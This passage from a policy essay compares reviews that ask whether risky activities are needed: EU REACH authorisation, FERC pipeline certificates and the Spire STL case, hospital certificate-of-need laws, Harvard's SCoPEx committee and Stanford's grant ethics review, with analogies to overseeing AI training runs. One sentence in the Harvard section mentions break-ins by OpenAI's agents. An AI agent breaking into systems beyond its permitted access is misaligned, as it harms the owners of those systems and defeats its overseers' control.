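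The planned reform of REACH was an obvious opportunity to do so, but the Commission shelved it. The Commission presented its ideas to national authorities in April 2025, and critics including Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, called the reform "absurd", according to ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision*. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. She said companies needed legal certainty.

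The Commission plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which does not require a new law. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that the Commission no longer appears to be considering changes to the authorisation procedure. Article 60(4) therefore stays as it is, and the essential-use criteria remain guidance.

The shelving of the reform was a mixed outcome for campaigners. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, had complained in *Too little, too late* that the Commission's draft adopted parts of Cefic's plan to limit the use of authorisation. But without a reform, known weaknesses in the current rules remain. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner quoted in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), notes that companies may replace a restricted substance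 with a chemically similar one that scientists have studied less. An alternatives test cannot prevent this if reviewers assume the substitute is safe because there is little evidence about it.

### Can officials judge what society needs?

Industry objects that officials cannot know what society needs. The same substance may have thousands of uses, and officials know few of them well. A chrome finish on a tap may look decorative, but a hospital might choose it because it is easy to clean. Needs also change, and a fabric that seems unimportant one year may be in short supply for protective masks the next. On this view, what customers will pay for is a better guide to what is worth having than officials' judgment.

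Food packaging shows how hard it can be to decide whether a use is essential. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that studies chemicals in packaging, accepts that packaging helps to deliver food and reduce waste. But in *EU sets ground rules for essential use of hazardous chemicals*, it recalls its comment that packaging also serves marketing and convenience, and that harmful substances in it are therefore likely not essential by definition. An official would have to decide which of these purposes a particular wrapper's coating serves.

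The main reply to industry is that a customer's payment doesn't account for harm to other people. Someone who buys a chrome-plated tap pays for the shine, but not for the cancer risk to the worker who plated it. A sale therefore shows that the buyer benefits, but not that the benefit is worth the harm to others. The same is true of the kind of long-term contract that American regulators accept as proof of need for gas pipelines.

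Officials can also often avoid the hardest judgements. Refusing the lead chromate permit did not require anyone to decide whether society needs yellow cranes, because the applicant had not shown that other pigments were unsuitable. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have ruled on essential uses for decades, but their experience is only partly reassuring because they dealt with a small number of chemicals and often with clear needs such as asthma treatment. Judging every use of all very harmful substances would be a much bigger task.

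The law firm Keller and Heckman raises a different objection in *The European Commission Issues Guidelines on Essential Uses*, which is that the 2024 concept contains no risk element. Officials could reject a decorative use that exposes hardly anyone while approving a medical use that exposes hundreds of workers. Supporters can answer that the concept covers only the most harmful substances, and that products may release them years later as waste. That is a good reason for caution, but some exposures still pose more risk than others. A reviewer who ignores the size of the risk may spend years arguing over uses that do almost no harm.

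Article 60(4) takes the size of the risk into account, but officials still have to judge what society needs when they choose how to measure benefits. If they measure benefits mainly by lost profits, an expensive luxury can count for more than a cheap medicine.

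## Gas pipelines: commercial demand as proof of need

In the United States, a company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline must show the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that the public needs it, usually by producing contracts with customers. FERC's commissioners decide by majority vote.

Section 7 of the Natural Gas Act of 1938 bars anyone from building an interstate pipeline without a certificate of "public convenience and necessity". FERC must refuse the certificate unless it finds that the public needs the pipeline now or will need it later, so the applicant bears the burden of proof. For terminals that import or export liquefied gas, the burden is reversed, and FERC must approve them unless it finds they would conflict with the public interest. Congress defined neither standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Natural Gas Act* (2026), so FERC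 largely decides for itself what counts as need.

Since 1947 the certificate has also given its holder the power of eminent domain. If a landowner refuses to sell a right of way, the company can take it through the courts and pay compensation. In 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed that companies can use this power even on land owned by a state. A finding of need therefore lets a business take other people's land as well as invest its own money.

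### The 1999 policy

*Certification of New Interstate Natural Gas Pipeline Facilities* (1999) sets out how FERC judges need. Until then, FERC had measured demand only by the share of a pipeline's capacity that customers had booked under long-term contracts. FERC concluded that this measure was too narrow, because the contracts showed little about benefits such as cleaner air or lower fuel prices, and relying on them made it hard to explain to landowners why a company needed their land.

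Under the 1999 policy, an existing pipeline company must first show that it can finance the project without subsidies from its current customers. It should then try to reduce the harm to three groups: its own customers, competing pipelines and their customers, and the landowners and communities along the route. If some harm remains, FERC weighs it against the public benefits in what it calls "essentially an economic test". Projects that pass go on to a separate environmental review, in which officials study the effects on the environment, such as on rivers and forests, and consider alternatives. The law behind that review does not require FERC to choose the least harmful alternative.

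The applicant can show need with contracts, forecasts of demand, expected savings for consumers or a comparison of demand with existing capacity. How much evidence it needs depends on how much harm it would do. Suppose one company has bought the right to cross every property on its route and will bring gas to a town that has none. It harms none of the three groups, so FERC asks for no further evidence of need. A second company has agreements with only half the landowners and wants to enter a city that already has two pipelines. It would have to show much larger benefits. (Both companies are invented.)

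FERC stopped requiring contracts for a set share of capacity, but still treated them as "significant evidence" of demand. In practice, it approved most projects based on contracts, according to the National Law Review.

There is a good argument for treating contracts as proof of need. A gas company that books pipeline space for years and doesn't use it loses a lot of money, whereas a consultant who overestimates demand loses little. Several companies told FERC in 1999 that it should not second-guess such decisions. But a contract does not show that existing pipelines were unable to carry the same gas, and it does not account for the harm to landowners. It is also weak evidence if the buyer is spending someone else's money.

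### One contract for Spire STL

Spire Missouri supplies gas to about 650,000 homes and businesses in and around St. Louis. In 2016 its affiliate, Spire STL Pipeline, announced plans for a 65-mile pipeline to the city, estimated to cost $220 million. Five pipelines already served the region, and its gas consumption had been roughly flat for two decades.

That August, Spire STL invited gas companies to book space in the pipeline, but none did. Spire STL then privately signed a contract with Spire Missouri for 87.5% of the capacity. Spire Missouri had declined to use other proposed pipelines, saying they did not make economic sense for its customers.

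The two companies had a reason to sign even if nobody needed the pipeline. A gas utility can pass its transport costs on to households, which cannot switch to another supplier. If it pays an affiliate for transport, the profit stays in the group instead of going to outside owners. Spire STL proposed a 14% return on shareholders' investment. Its other financial figures imply that shareholders would fund half the cost, or $110 million, and earn about $15 million a year at first.

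Spire STL agreed that the pipeline would not serve new demand. It claimed other benefits, including access to new gas fields, a route that avoided an earthquake zone, and an end to using propane to meet peak demand. Spire Missouri had used propane this way on only three days between 2013 and 2018.

Missouri's utility regulator doubted the need for the project, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, asked FERC to look closely at the contract. FERC declined to require a market study. It found no significant difference between the cost of gas from the new pipeline and from existing ones, but would not "second guess" Spire Missouri's business decision. In August 2018 it approved the pipeline by three votes to two.

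EDF took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, which overturned the approval in June 2021. Judge Edwards (2021), in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, wrote that evidence of market need is "too easy to manipulate" when the pipeline and its only customer belong to the same group. FERC had relied on a single contract between affiliates although demand was flat. It had not found that the pipeline would save money, and it had listed benefits without checking whether they were real.

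The court did not rule out affiliate contracts as evidence of need. In an earlier case, it had let FERC give them full weight. But only four of the eight contracts for the pipeline in that case were with affiliates, and FERC had found no evidence of self-dealing.

### A need that the pipeline created

By the time the court ruled, the pipeline had been running for 19 months. Opponents of a certificate must ask FERC to reconsider before they can sue. EDF did so in September 2018, and FERC issued an order giving itself unlimited time to reply. In the meantime, Spire STL built the pipeline, whose estimated cost rose to $287 million. The company brought eminent domain cases against more than 100 landowners, covering over 200 acres. The pipeline opened on 14 November 2019, and FERC rejected EDF's request a week later.

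The court cancelled the certificate anyway. It feared that leaving the certificate in force would encourage FERC to let companies build first and to review their projects properly later.

Cancelling the certificate did not return Spire Missouri to its earlier gas supply. Spire STL warned that up to 175,000 customers could lose their gas that winter if the pipeline closed. FERC issued a 90-day emergency certificate in September 2021 and a longer temporary one in December. The *Order on Remand and Reissuing Certificates* (2022) recounts FERC's finding that Spire Missouri could not get enough capacity on other pipelines, and could not rebuild the equipment it had taken out of service because it was relying on the new pipeline.

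In December 2022 FERC granted a new permanent certificate. Richard Glick, who had voted against the pipeline in 2018 and now chaired the commission, supported it "reluctantly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Spire Gas Pipeline Backed by Regulator After Court Rejection* (2022). FERC said it no longer had to decide how much weight the original contract deserved, because current conditions showed the pipeline was needed.

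A refusal in 2018 would have left St. Louis with the five pipelines it already had, but a refusal in 2022 could have left thousands of homes without heating. The need was real by then, but the applicant and its affiliate had created it. The harm to landowners now carried little weight because most of it had already happened. If applicants expect reviewers to reason this way, they have an incentive to build as fast as they can.

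It is less clear whether the pipeline was bad for gas customers. FERC's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2023) put the cost of delivered gas at $6.36 per dekatherm (a unit of energy) through the new pipeline and $6.70 through the main existing one. Spire STL's return was about 8%, well below the permitted 14%, and staff at Missouri's regulator judged the decision to build reasonable. But FERC relied partly on information from Spire STL, and these figures describe the market after the pipeline was built, so they do not show what customers would have paid without it. FERC declined to investigate the alleged self-dealing further.

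One commissioner who voted for the new certificate wrote that the case was "not a pretty one". In FERC's record of the vote, the commissioner concluded that looking only at the contract had been a costly shortcut for everyone, including Spire STL.

FERC has since removed one safeguard against a repeat. In 2020 the appeals court stopped it from using open-ended delays to keep opponents out of court, and FERC then generally barred companies from starting construction while it considered requests to reconsider a pipeline's approval. FERC dropped that rule in 2025, despite objections from landowners. Opponents can now sue sooner, but EDF's lawsuit alone took 17 months, so a company may still finish a pipeline before a court rules on the approval.

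### Contrary evidence and few refusals

The same court went further in *New Jersey Conservation Foundation v. FERC* (2024). The pipeline company Transco wanted to expand its capacity to supply New Jersey and nearby states. Gas utilities outside its corporate group had booked space, so its case did not depend on a contract with an affiliate. But a study for New Jersey's authorities had found that existing pipelines could meet the state's needs, and state laws called for lower gas use. The court held that FERC had not adequately explained why the contracts outweighed this evidence. It also faulted FERC's treatment of greenhouse gas emissions, and cancelled the certificate.

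The ruling matters because even a genuine contract shows only that a buyer wants the capacity. The buyer may only want a spare route or a cheaper supplier, and a state may reasonably decide that neither justifies another pipeline. But the expansion was already operating, and FERC restored the certificate in January 2025.

FERC almost never refuses a pipeline. A US House subcommittee reported in 2020 that the commission had approved more than 1,000 applications over two decades and rejected six. The count includes small additions to existing pipelines and leaves out projects that companies abandoned before a decision.

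In one of its rare refusals, FERC turned down the Pacific Connector pipeline in Oregon in 2016 because the developers had not shown that it was needed. The pipeline had no contracts with customers and would have crossed the land of hundreds of owners, most of whom had not agreed to it. The developers applied again with a contract that committed nearly all the capacity to their own export terminal, and FERC approved the pipeline in 2020. The developers gave up the project the following year.

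FERC tried to tighten its policy in February 2022. Contracts alone would no longer have been enough to prove need, and contracts with affiliates would generally have been insufficient, according to the lawyers Pincus, Diamond and Cunningham (2022) in *FERC’s Updated Certificate Policy and Interim GHG Mitigation Policy Statements*. Five weeks later, after criticism in Congress, FERC changed the new policy to a draft. The 1999 policy remains in place, but the court rulings now limit how far FERC can rely on contracts when there is good evidence against them.

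### Protection for established firms

A rule against unnecessary pipelines can also keep out competitors. If existing pipelines can carry all the gas a city uses, a reviewer may conclude that the city does not need another, even if competition from a new one would lower prices. Market Hub Partners, a gas storage company, told FERC in 1999 that established firms raised safety and environmental objections when their real concern was their market share.

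FERC replied that it did not have to protect pipelines from competition but would consider their losses. One reason is that when a pipeline loses business, its remaining customers may have to pay for the unused capacity. In the Spire case, Enable MRT, the established pipeline, carried most of Spire Missouri's gas and stood to lose from the project. It was also among the first to point out that the contract proved little. A reviewer who ignored competitors would have missed this useful evidence, although Enable MRT had an obvious interest in the outcome.

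Economists have studied this problem most closely in American hospitals. In the 1960s, states began requiring hospitals to obtain a certificate of need before adding beds or buying expensive equipment. Legislators feared that hospitals would fill unnecessary beds and pass the cost on to insurers. A federal law of 1974 pushed other states to follow. Congress repealed it in 1986, and some states then dropped their laws. About 35 kept some version, and existing hospitals can often object to a newcomer's application. Because some states dropped their laws and others didn't, researchers can compare the two groups, or follow a state before and after repeal.

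Certificate-of-need laws appear to reduce the number of hospitals. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found about 30% fewer hospitals per person in states with these laws than in states without them. The study controlled for differences such as income and age, but the states may differ in other ways. Its publisher, the Mercatus Center, favours deregulation and had suggested in 1999 that FERC let companies propose pipelines without any certification requirement.

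There is less evidence that the laws save money. In *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (1998), Conover and Sloan compared states over time. Long-established laws were associated with about 5% lower acute care spending per person, but not with a significant reduction in total health spending. Spending did not surge in states that repealed their laws.

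Certificate-of-need laws might still improve quality, because surgeons who operate more often tend to get better results. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) examined 911,407 older patients who had heart bypass surgery between 1994 and 1999. The odds of death were 22% higher in states without the laws than in states that had them throughout the period. The average hospital performed 104 of these operations a year in states without the laws, compared with 191 in states that had them throughout. But the study compared different states, so hospitals in one group may have been better for other reasons.

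Studies of repeal avoid part of that problem and do not support the same conclusion. Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009), in *Certificate of Need (CON) for Cardiac Care*, found that more hospitals offered heart surgery after states dropped their laws, and each performed fewer operations. Death rates after bypass surgery fell relative to states that kept the laws, but the difference did not last. Pennsylvania ended its certificate-of-need programme in 1996. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that new heart surgery programmes then opened there and more patients went to the better surgeons, but they estimated that the gains roughly equalled the cost of the extra programmes.

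The evidence that these laws keep out competitors is stronger than the evidence that they cut costs or save lives. Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 studies and found no definitive answer on spending or health outcomes, though they estimated that the laws' costs probably exceeded their benefits.

This is a serious objection to reviews meant mainly to prevent wasteful investment, since investors who bear their own losses already have a reason to avoid waste. It is weaker when an activity endangers outsiders, because competition does not protect a landowner on the route or a worker who handles a carcinogen. A reviewer can also limit how much the review protects existing firms by counting harm to the public but not those firms' lost profits. This distinction would matter just as much if established AI developers objected to a newcomer's training run.

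## Two reviews without legal force: a geoengineering test and Stanford's AI grants

FERC can refuse a pipeline because Congress gave it that power. No law required Harvard to set up a review for one experiment related to cooling the planet, or Stanford to set up one for a programme of AI grants. Both reviews focused mainly on what other people might later do with the research, which ordinary research ethics committees do not consider.

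### What ethics committees leave out

At American universities, committees called institutional review boards review research on human volunteers before it starts. They follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation based on the Belmont Report. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the risks to participants must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. But the committee should not count as risks the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

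Suppose a team pays 200 volunteers to argue with a chatbot and records which of its arguments change their minds. The ethics committee checks that the volunteers have agreed to take part and their answers will stay private. It does not consider whether a political party could use the results to manipulate millions of voters. If the team used old public debates instead of volunteers, the committee might not review the project at all. According to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), many committees decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

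The rule is lopsided because committees weigh the importance of the knowledge a project may produce but not the harmful uses of it. Some universities correct this by leaving out distant benefits too. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* bars committees from treating long-range effects as benefits of a study. Committees also look beyond the volunteers more often than the rule requires, and HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that they commonly consider risks to other people and their communities. For instance, a volunteer in a study of an infection might pass it to a relative. But that harm would come from carrying out the research, whereas the political party's manipulation would come from using its results.

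There are good reasons for the exclusion. Without it, a committee could block a study of drug laws because its members disliked the policy that the findings might support. A few academics are also unlikely to predict how a discovery will be used. These reasons support giving the question to a different reviewer, but the Common Rule does not assign it to anyone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examined why ethics committees struggle with AI, using eight interviews and a series of workshops with 42 people from research institutions. Committee members are often unpaid and lack the time or training to assess AI projects. The committees' principles come from medicine, where researchers deal directly with patients, whereas AI researchers may use data from people they never meet. Many guidelines exempt publicly available data from review. Companies' own committees often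 keep their decisions secret. Controversial projects had passed ethics review, including image recognition software that supposedly identified gay people.

Committees also usually review a project only once, before it starts, when many harms are hard to foresee. The institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects several times, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish. The idea of staged review has since reached the largest AI companies, as Amodei's 2026 proposal shows. His reviews would come earlier than the institute's second one, which would have been too late to prevent the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

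### Harvard's committee

Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). They planned to release a tiny amount of reflective material about 20 km above the ground and measure how the particles behaved. The results would have helped scientists assess solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

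SCoPEx itself was almost harmless. Parson (2020), in *Comment on the Proposed Governance Framework*, noted that it would not affect the weather or climate and seemed to need only standard aviation permits. Critics feared what it might lead to, such as a gradual slide into bigger experiments and full use, weaker efforts to cut emissions, or conflict between countries. The Common Rule leaves out long-range effects like these, and it would not have applied anyway because the experiment had no human subjects.

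In 2019 Harvard's engineering dean and its vice provost for research set up an advisory committee. Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance* describes how they tried to keep it independent of the scientists. Three people from outside Harvard recommended a chair with no significant ties to the team, then helped the chair find members. But Keutsch, who led the experiment, had a say in the committee's terms of reference, and the committee's coordinator worked at the engineering school where Keith was a professor.

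Harvard asked the committee "if and under what conditions" the experiment could proceed, according to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*. The committee was to advise on the experiment's scientific quality, importance and risks, how well the team managed those risks, and how to involve the public, and it could raise any other issue it thought necessary. Its advice did not bind Harvard, but the scientists promised not to conduct any flights without its formal recommendation.

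### The Swedish test flight

The team first wanted to test its balloon and equipment. In December 2020 it announced a flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The balloon would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The Keutsch Group called the test a fairly standard flight and cited an estimate of more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019.

In *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* (2020), which Alan Robock forwarded to a mailing list, the committee said it would review the flight's finances, legality and technical soundness by 15 February, then recommend for or against the flight. None of the three reviews covered whether the flight was worth doing.

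The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that would launch the balloon, called a favourable recommendation a "basic prerequisite" in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), but kept the final decision for itself. It would fly the balloon only if the test was legal and ethically appropriate.

Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. Nobody from the project had consulted them. They heard about the flight from an indigenous network that campaigns against geoengineering, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). In the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected to the lack of consultation and to the technology, which they said carried a risk of catastrophic consequences. The council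 later wrote in its *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project* that there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing the project in Sweden or anywhere else.

On 31 March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, in agreement with the Harvard committee. Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported in the New York Times that the committee recommended suspending test flights until it could make a final recommendation based on "robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden". The committee expected this to delay the flight until 2022.

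The committee's recommendation addressed the complaint about consultation, but it did not settle whether the research should happen. People who reject a technology gain little from discussing how to test it. In June the Saami Council wrote to Harvard asking it to end the project, and more than 30 indigenous organisations signed the letter.

The council had a practical reason to object early. *Dimming the midnight sun?* explains that consultation with indigenous peoples has often begun only after the important decisions, when a developer has already spent money and a refusal is unlikely. The landowners along the Spire pipeline had the same problem. Indigenous groups do sometimes agree, however. Researchers who tested a way to brighten clouds near the Great Barrier Reef first obtained the consent of the local indigenous organisation, and one of its observers took part.

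The consultation in Sweden never took place. In August 2023 the scientists told the committee that they had suspended work on SCoPEx, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. Committee co-chair Sikina Jinnah and some other members would have wanted more work on public engagement before recommending the experiment, according to UC Santa Cruz, where she is a professor. Because Keutsch gave up the project himself, Harvard never had to decide whether to follow advice against it.

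### Whether the committee could have refused

Formally, the committee was free to find the experiment unnecessary, because Harvard had asked for advice on its importance and on whether and how it should proceed. Harvard's list of questions did not include an alternatives test, but the committee could have chosen to apply one, for example by asking whether laboratory work or computer models could answer the experiment's research questions.

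In practice, such a finding was unlikely. Harvard wanted SCoPEx to contribute to an international research programme that included "useful field experiments", and the scientists hoped that good governance would increase support for them. The committee also started work several years after planning began. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired it for a time, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that critics accused it of existing only to justify the project.

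Some of the committee's leaders also thought this kind of research should continue under proper oversight. Talati (2024), Jinnah's co-chair, warns in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* against limiting worthwhile research too early. A reviewer can hold that view and still reject a particular experiment, but anyone opposed to all solar geoengineering research would have had little reason to expect this committee to agree.

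The Swedish Space Corporation could stop the flight because the team needed its launch site. It did not have to prove that the experiment was dangerous or unnecessary, but its decision applied only to its own site, and Keith said the group was considering a test in the United States instead. An AI company that owns its data centres does not need another organisation's site for its training runs.

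### One experiment or the whole technology

Parson thought a single experiment with a "vanishingly small" environmental impact was the wrong place to judge solar geoengineering. Keutsch's team could make its balloon safer, but the balloon's design would not affect how governments might use the technology decades later. If researchers had to justify the whole field before every small experiment, those with less money and time than Harvard might abandon useful studies, including ones that would reveal the technology's dangers.

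He proposed separating the two questions. The SCoPEx committee would consult mainly the people the experiment might directly affect. A different body, with a wider membership and mandate, would involve the public in decisions about geoengineering research as a whole. UK radiation law similarly separates decisions about a class of practice from decisions about particular sites.

Parson acknowledged that no existing body was well equipped for the wider question. The Saami Council had therefore sent its objection to a committee poorly placed to answer it, but no other body was better placed. Without a suitable body, scientists could carry out a series of experiments, each harmless and slightly larger than the last, and nobody would decide whether the series should continue. AI training runs could pass review in the same way if each model were only slightly more capable than the one before.

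A voluntary review may also make scientists more secretive. Bedsworth quotes a lead investigator as saying that if they did this again, "we won't be open in the same way". Scientists who regret inviting a review can avoid one next time, unless someone has the power to require one. Bedsworth contrasts this with Alameda, California, where elected officials ordered researchers to stop spraying salt from the deck of the USS Hornet. She respects their decision but thinks it was partly due to the lack of an open review beforehand.

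### Stanford's condition for grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has more power over researchers than Harvard's committee had, because an AI institute at the university does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review to make researchers think about harm to society before settling on their methods.

One team, from medicine and electrical engineering, wanted to use sensors to measure people's stress at work. Like every applicant, it had to submit a statement with its grant proposal. The statement had to describe the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design would reduce them. The team recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use its sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously.

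The institute first judged the proposals on their merits and sent the ones it wanted to fund to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knew the general field and one with a different background. They scored their level of concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The researchers saw only the comments. The panel then met to discuss the most difficult cases.

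The panel cleared some projects immediately and asked other teams to respond. The stress researchers had to explain which features of their design would address the risks. Their reply covered how they would protect data during the project, but not what might happen once a company sold the technology. They then agreed that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features and why they mattered. The panel accepted this and recommended the grant.

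In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

In their own statements, the seed applicants most often mentioned unrepresentative data or participants (18 of the 35). Panellists most often raised harm to particular groups (11 proposals), followed by failure to involve a wide enough range of people (8) and possible misuse (8). In 26 of the 35 proposals, they pointed out at least one issue that the researchers had missed. One concern about a larger project to build AI tutors was that schools might use them to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

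Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed applicants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked to respond during the review. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if required.

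The interviews suggest that the review had a modest effect on most designs. Researchers from 15 projects took part, and four could name a specific change they had made. One team reconsidered its main research question and decided to put privacy first. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. The study did not measure what the researchers would have done without the review. Some had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so the survey probably overstates a typical AI researcher's reaction.

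### Changes to projects but no refusals

The survey is reasonable evidence that the review changed some projects. It cannot show whether the panel was willing to reject one, because the panel approved all 41 proposals. Those approvals do not prove that it was unwilling, since a panel that rejected an average of one proposal in 20 would still have about a 12% chance of approving 41 in a row.

The design of the review is better evidence. Bernstein and colleagues wanted panellists to coach researchers rather than act as gatekeepers, and regarded a recommendation against funding as a last resort. The institute already wanted to fund a proposal by the time the panel saw it, and would make the final decision even if the panel recommended against funding. The American group that reviewed pathogen research under P3CO was in a similar position, but it found some of the work unacceptable.

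The Stanford panel also did little of what a necessity review requires. It considered risks in light of a project's possible benefits, but a medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". Applicants did not have to rule out a less harmful project that could produce the same benefits. In the stress project, the discussion was about making the sensors less intrusive. A necessity reviewer would also have asked whether employers should be able to measure their workers' stress at all, and whether a company could learn enough from an anonymous questionnaire.

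One application did raise the question of the baseline. A team planning to analyse satellite-style images for environmental research admitted that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. It argued that the added risk was small because those governments could already collect the data to build their own models. The panel replied that this relied on an assumption about what such governments would find useful, and suggested collecting evidence on how people were already under surveillance. But it recommended the grant without requiring an answer, which a reviewer who wanted to keep the burden of proof on the applicant would have insisted on.

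Making review a condition of funding reaches researchers who would never volunteer for it, but a Stanford researcher with another grant could skip the review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies, which do not depend on grants, could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff. For a frontier model the most important resource is computing time, but the company would still decide whether to withhold it.

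## What the cases show about independence and refusal

Stanford's panel approved every proposal it saw, and most reviewers with legal powers approve nearly every proposal they see. The table compares the six cases. Where a field has had several kinds of review, the table shows the one with the clearest record of decisions.

| Case | Trigger | Decider | Power | Burden of proof | Alternatives test | Who writes the benefit case | Approval rate |
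|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation (UK) | New class of practice | Minister | Refuse | Applicant | No | Applicant | 5 of 6 since 2004 |
| Animal experiments (Germany) | Each project | State authority | Refuse, but must approve if legal conditions are met | Shared: scientist gives reasons, authority must defend a refusal | Yes, for the same result | Scientist | Over 99% |
| Pathogen research (US, P3CO) | Referral by the funder | Funder, advised by a review group | Withhold federal money | Applicant, in effect | Yes, if equally effective | Scientist | 2 of 4 |
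| Chemicals (EU, REACH) | Use of a listed substance after its ban date | European Commission with member states | Refuse | Applicant | Yes | Company | Almost all |
| Gas pipelines (US) | Each interstate pipeline | FERC | Refuse | Applicant | Only in the environmental review | Company | Over 99% |
| No legal force: Harvard | One experiment | University, advised by a committee | Advise | Not set | Not required | Scientists | No final decision |
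| No legal force: Stanford | Each grant proposal | AI institute, advised by a panel | Advise, and hold the grant until review ends | Not set | No | Researchers | 41 of 41 |

The power to refuse does not predict refusals. FERC and the German authorities can stop a project outright but hardly ever do, while the P3CO group turned down work in half its cases even though it could only advise. What triggers a review better explains the difference, because the P3CO group saw only projects that a funder had picked out as unusually dangerous.

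### What a high approval rate proves

A high approval rate by itself shows very little about how strict a regulator is. In a hypothetical example, a lenient regulator and a strict one each receive 100 applications and approve 99. Under the lenient regulator, 100 scientists have an idea for an experiment and all of them apply. Under the strict one, 200 scientists have an idea, but 60 drop theirs after reading the rules and 40 more drop theirs after an inspector questions them. Each regulator refuses only one application, but the strict one has stopped about half of the experiments.

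Critics tend to assume that a reviewer with a high approval rate is a rubber stamp. *Over 99 percent of all animal experiment applications in Germany are approved*, by the campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments (Ärzte gegen Tierversuche), gives the fullest figures behind that charge. The group questioned every state authority and found that they rejected 56 of the 6,723 applications scientists submitted between 2022 and 2024, or 0.83%.

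The rejection rate was 0.75% in 2015–17, before Germany changed its law in 2021 to strengthen the review. Strittmatter (2019), a biologist at the group, suggested two causes for the low rate: the law allowed experiments for very broad purposes, and authorities could only check whether an application was plausible. The reform was meant to fix the second, yet refusals barely rose. Either the broad purposes matter more or officials have kept their old habits.

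The usual defence of high approval rates is that weak projects fail before anyone formally refuses them. German applicants withdrew 4 to 5% of their applications, about five or six times the number that authorities rejected. Even if all the withdrawn applications had gone on to fail, about 94% of applications would still have passed. Withdrawals matter far more in the UK radiation cases, where counting the seven withdrawn applications as failures would cut the approval rate from five in six to five in 13.

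Hansard (1991) records a Home Office minister telling the British Parliament that inspectors discussed the vast majority of animal projects with applicants at an early stage, and that many applicants redrafted theirs. Applicants whose justification was insufficient normally withdrew or went no further. The number of formal refusals under such a system is therefore a very poor measure of how strict the inspectors are.

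Early discussion can improve a project without testing whether anyone needs it. According to FERC's *Natural Gas Pipelines*, the commission's staff help resolve objections before a company files, which produces better applications. This process might move a pipeline away from a school, but the company could still build one that duplicates an existing pipeline.

A reviewer may also approve nearly everything on purpose. In Mondaq's *When FERC Saved Its Most Successful Action in History From Itself*, the economist Makholm praises FERC's 1999 policy for removing the commission as a decision-maker and leaving the choice of pipelines largely to a competitive market. This position is coherent, but if FERC's approval rate is a deliberate policy, its certificate is not much of a necessity review.

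Better records would help separate these explanations. If regulators recorded why applicants withdrew, outsiders could tell a failed project from one that lost its funding. Comparing the first and final versions of an application would show whether the review had changed the design or only the paperwork. Approval rates also omit the conditions attached to a permit. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) "partially" granted a permit under REACH, with an expiry date, which would count as a full approval in such a rate.

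Projects that nobody proposes leave no record. To estimate how many there are, researchers would have to compare activity before and after a rule takes effect, or between places with and without it, as economists did with American hospitals. Later audits could check whether approved projects delivered their promised benefits.

Existing records give the defence limited support. Many German states do not record changes to approved experiments, and the changes that others report are often formal, such as new staff. *Animal Research* (2025), from Germany's main research funder, the DFG, calls for less bureaucracy, but a slow and expensive procedure is not necessarily rigorous. At Stanford, few of the researchers interviewed could name a specific change. The scientists in both projects that P3CO approved had to alter their plans, so that review was clearly more than a formality.

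The Bristol study comes closest to a later audit, and it found very few animal experiments permissible in retrospect. Its experiments predate the current rules, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that weak projects drop out before approval.

### The Gujarat experiment

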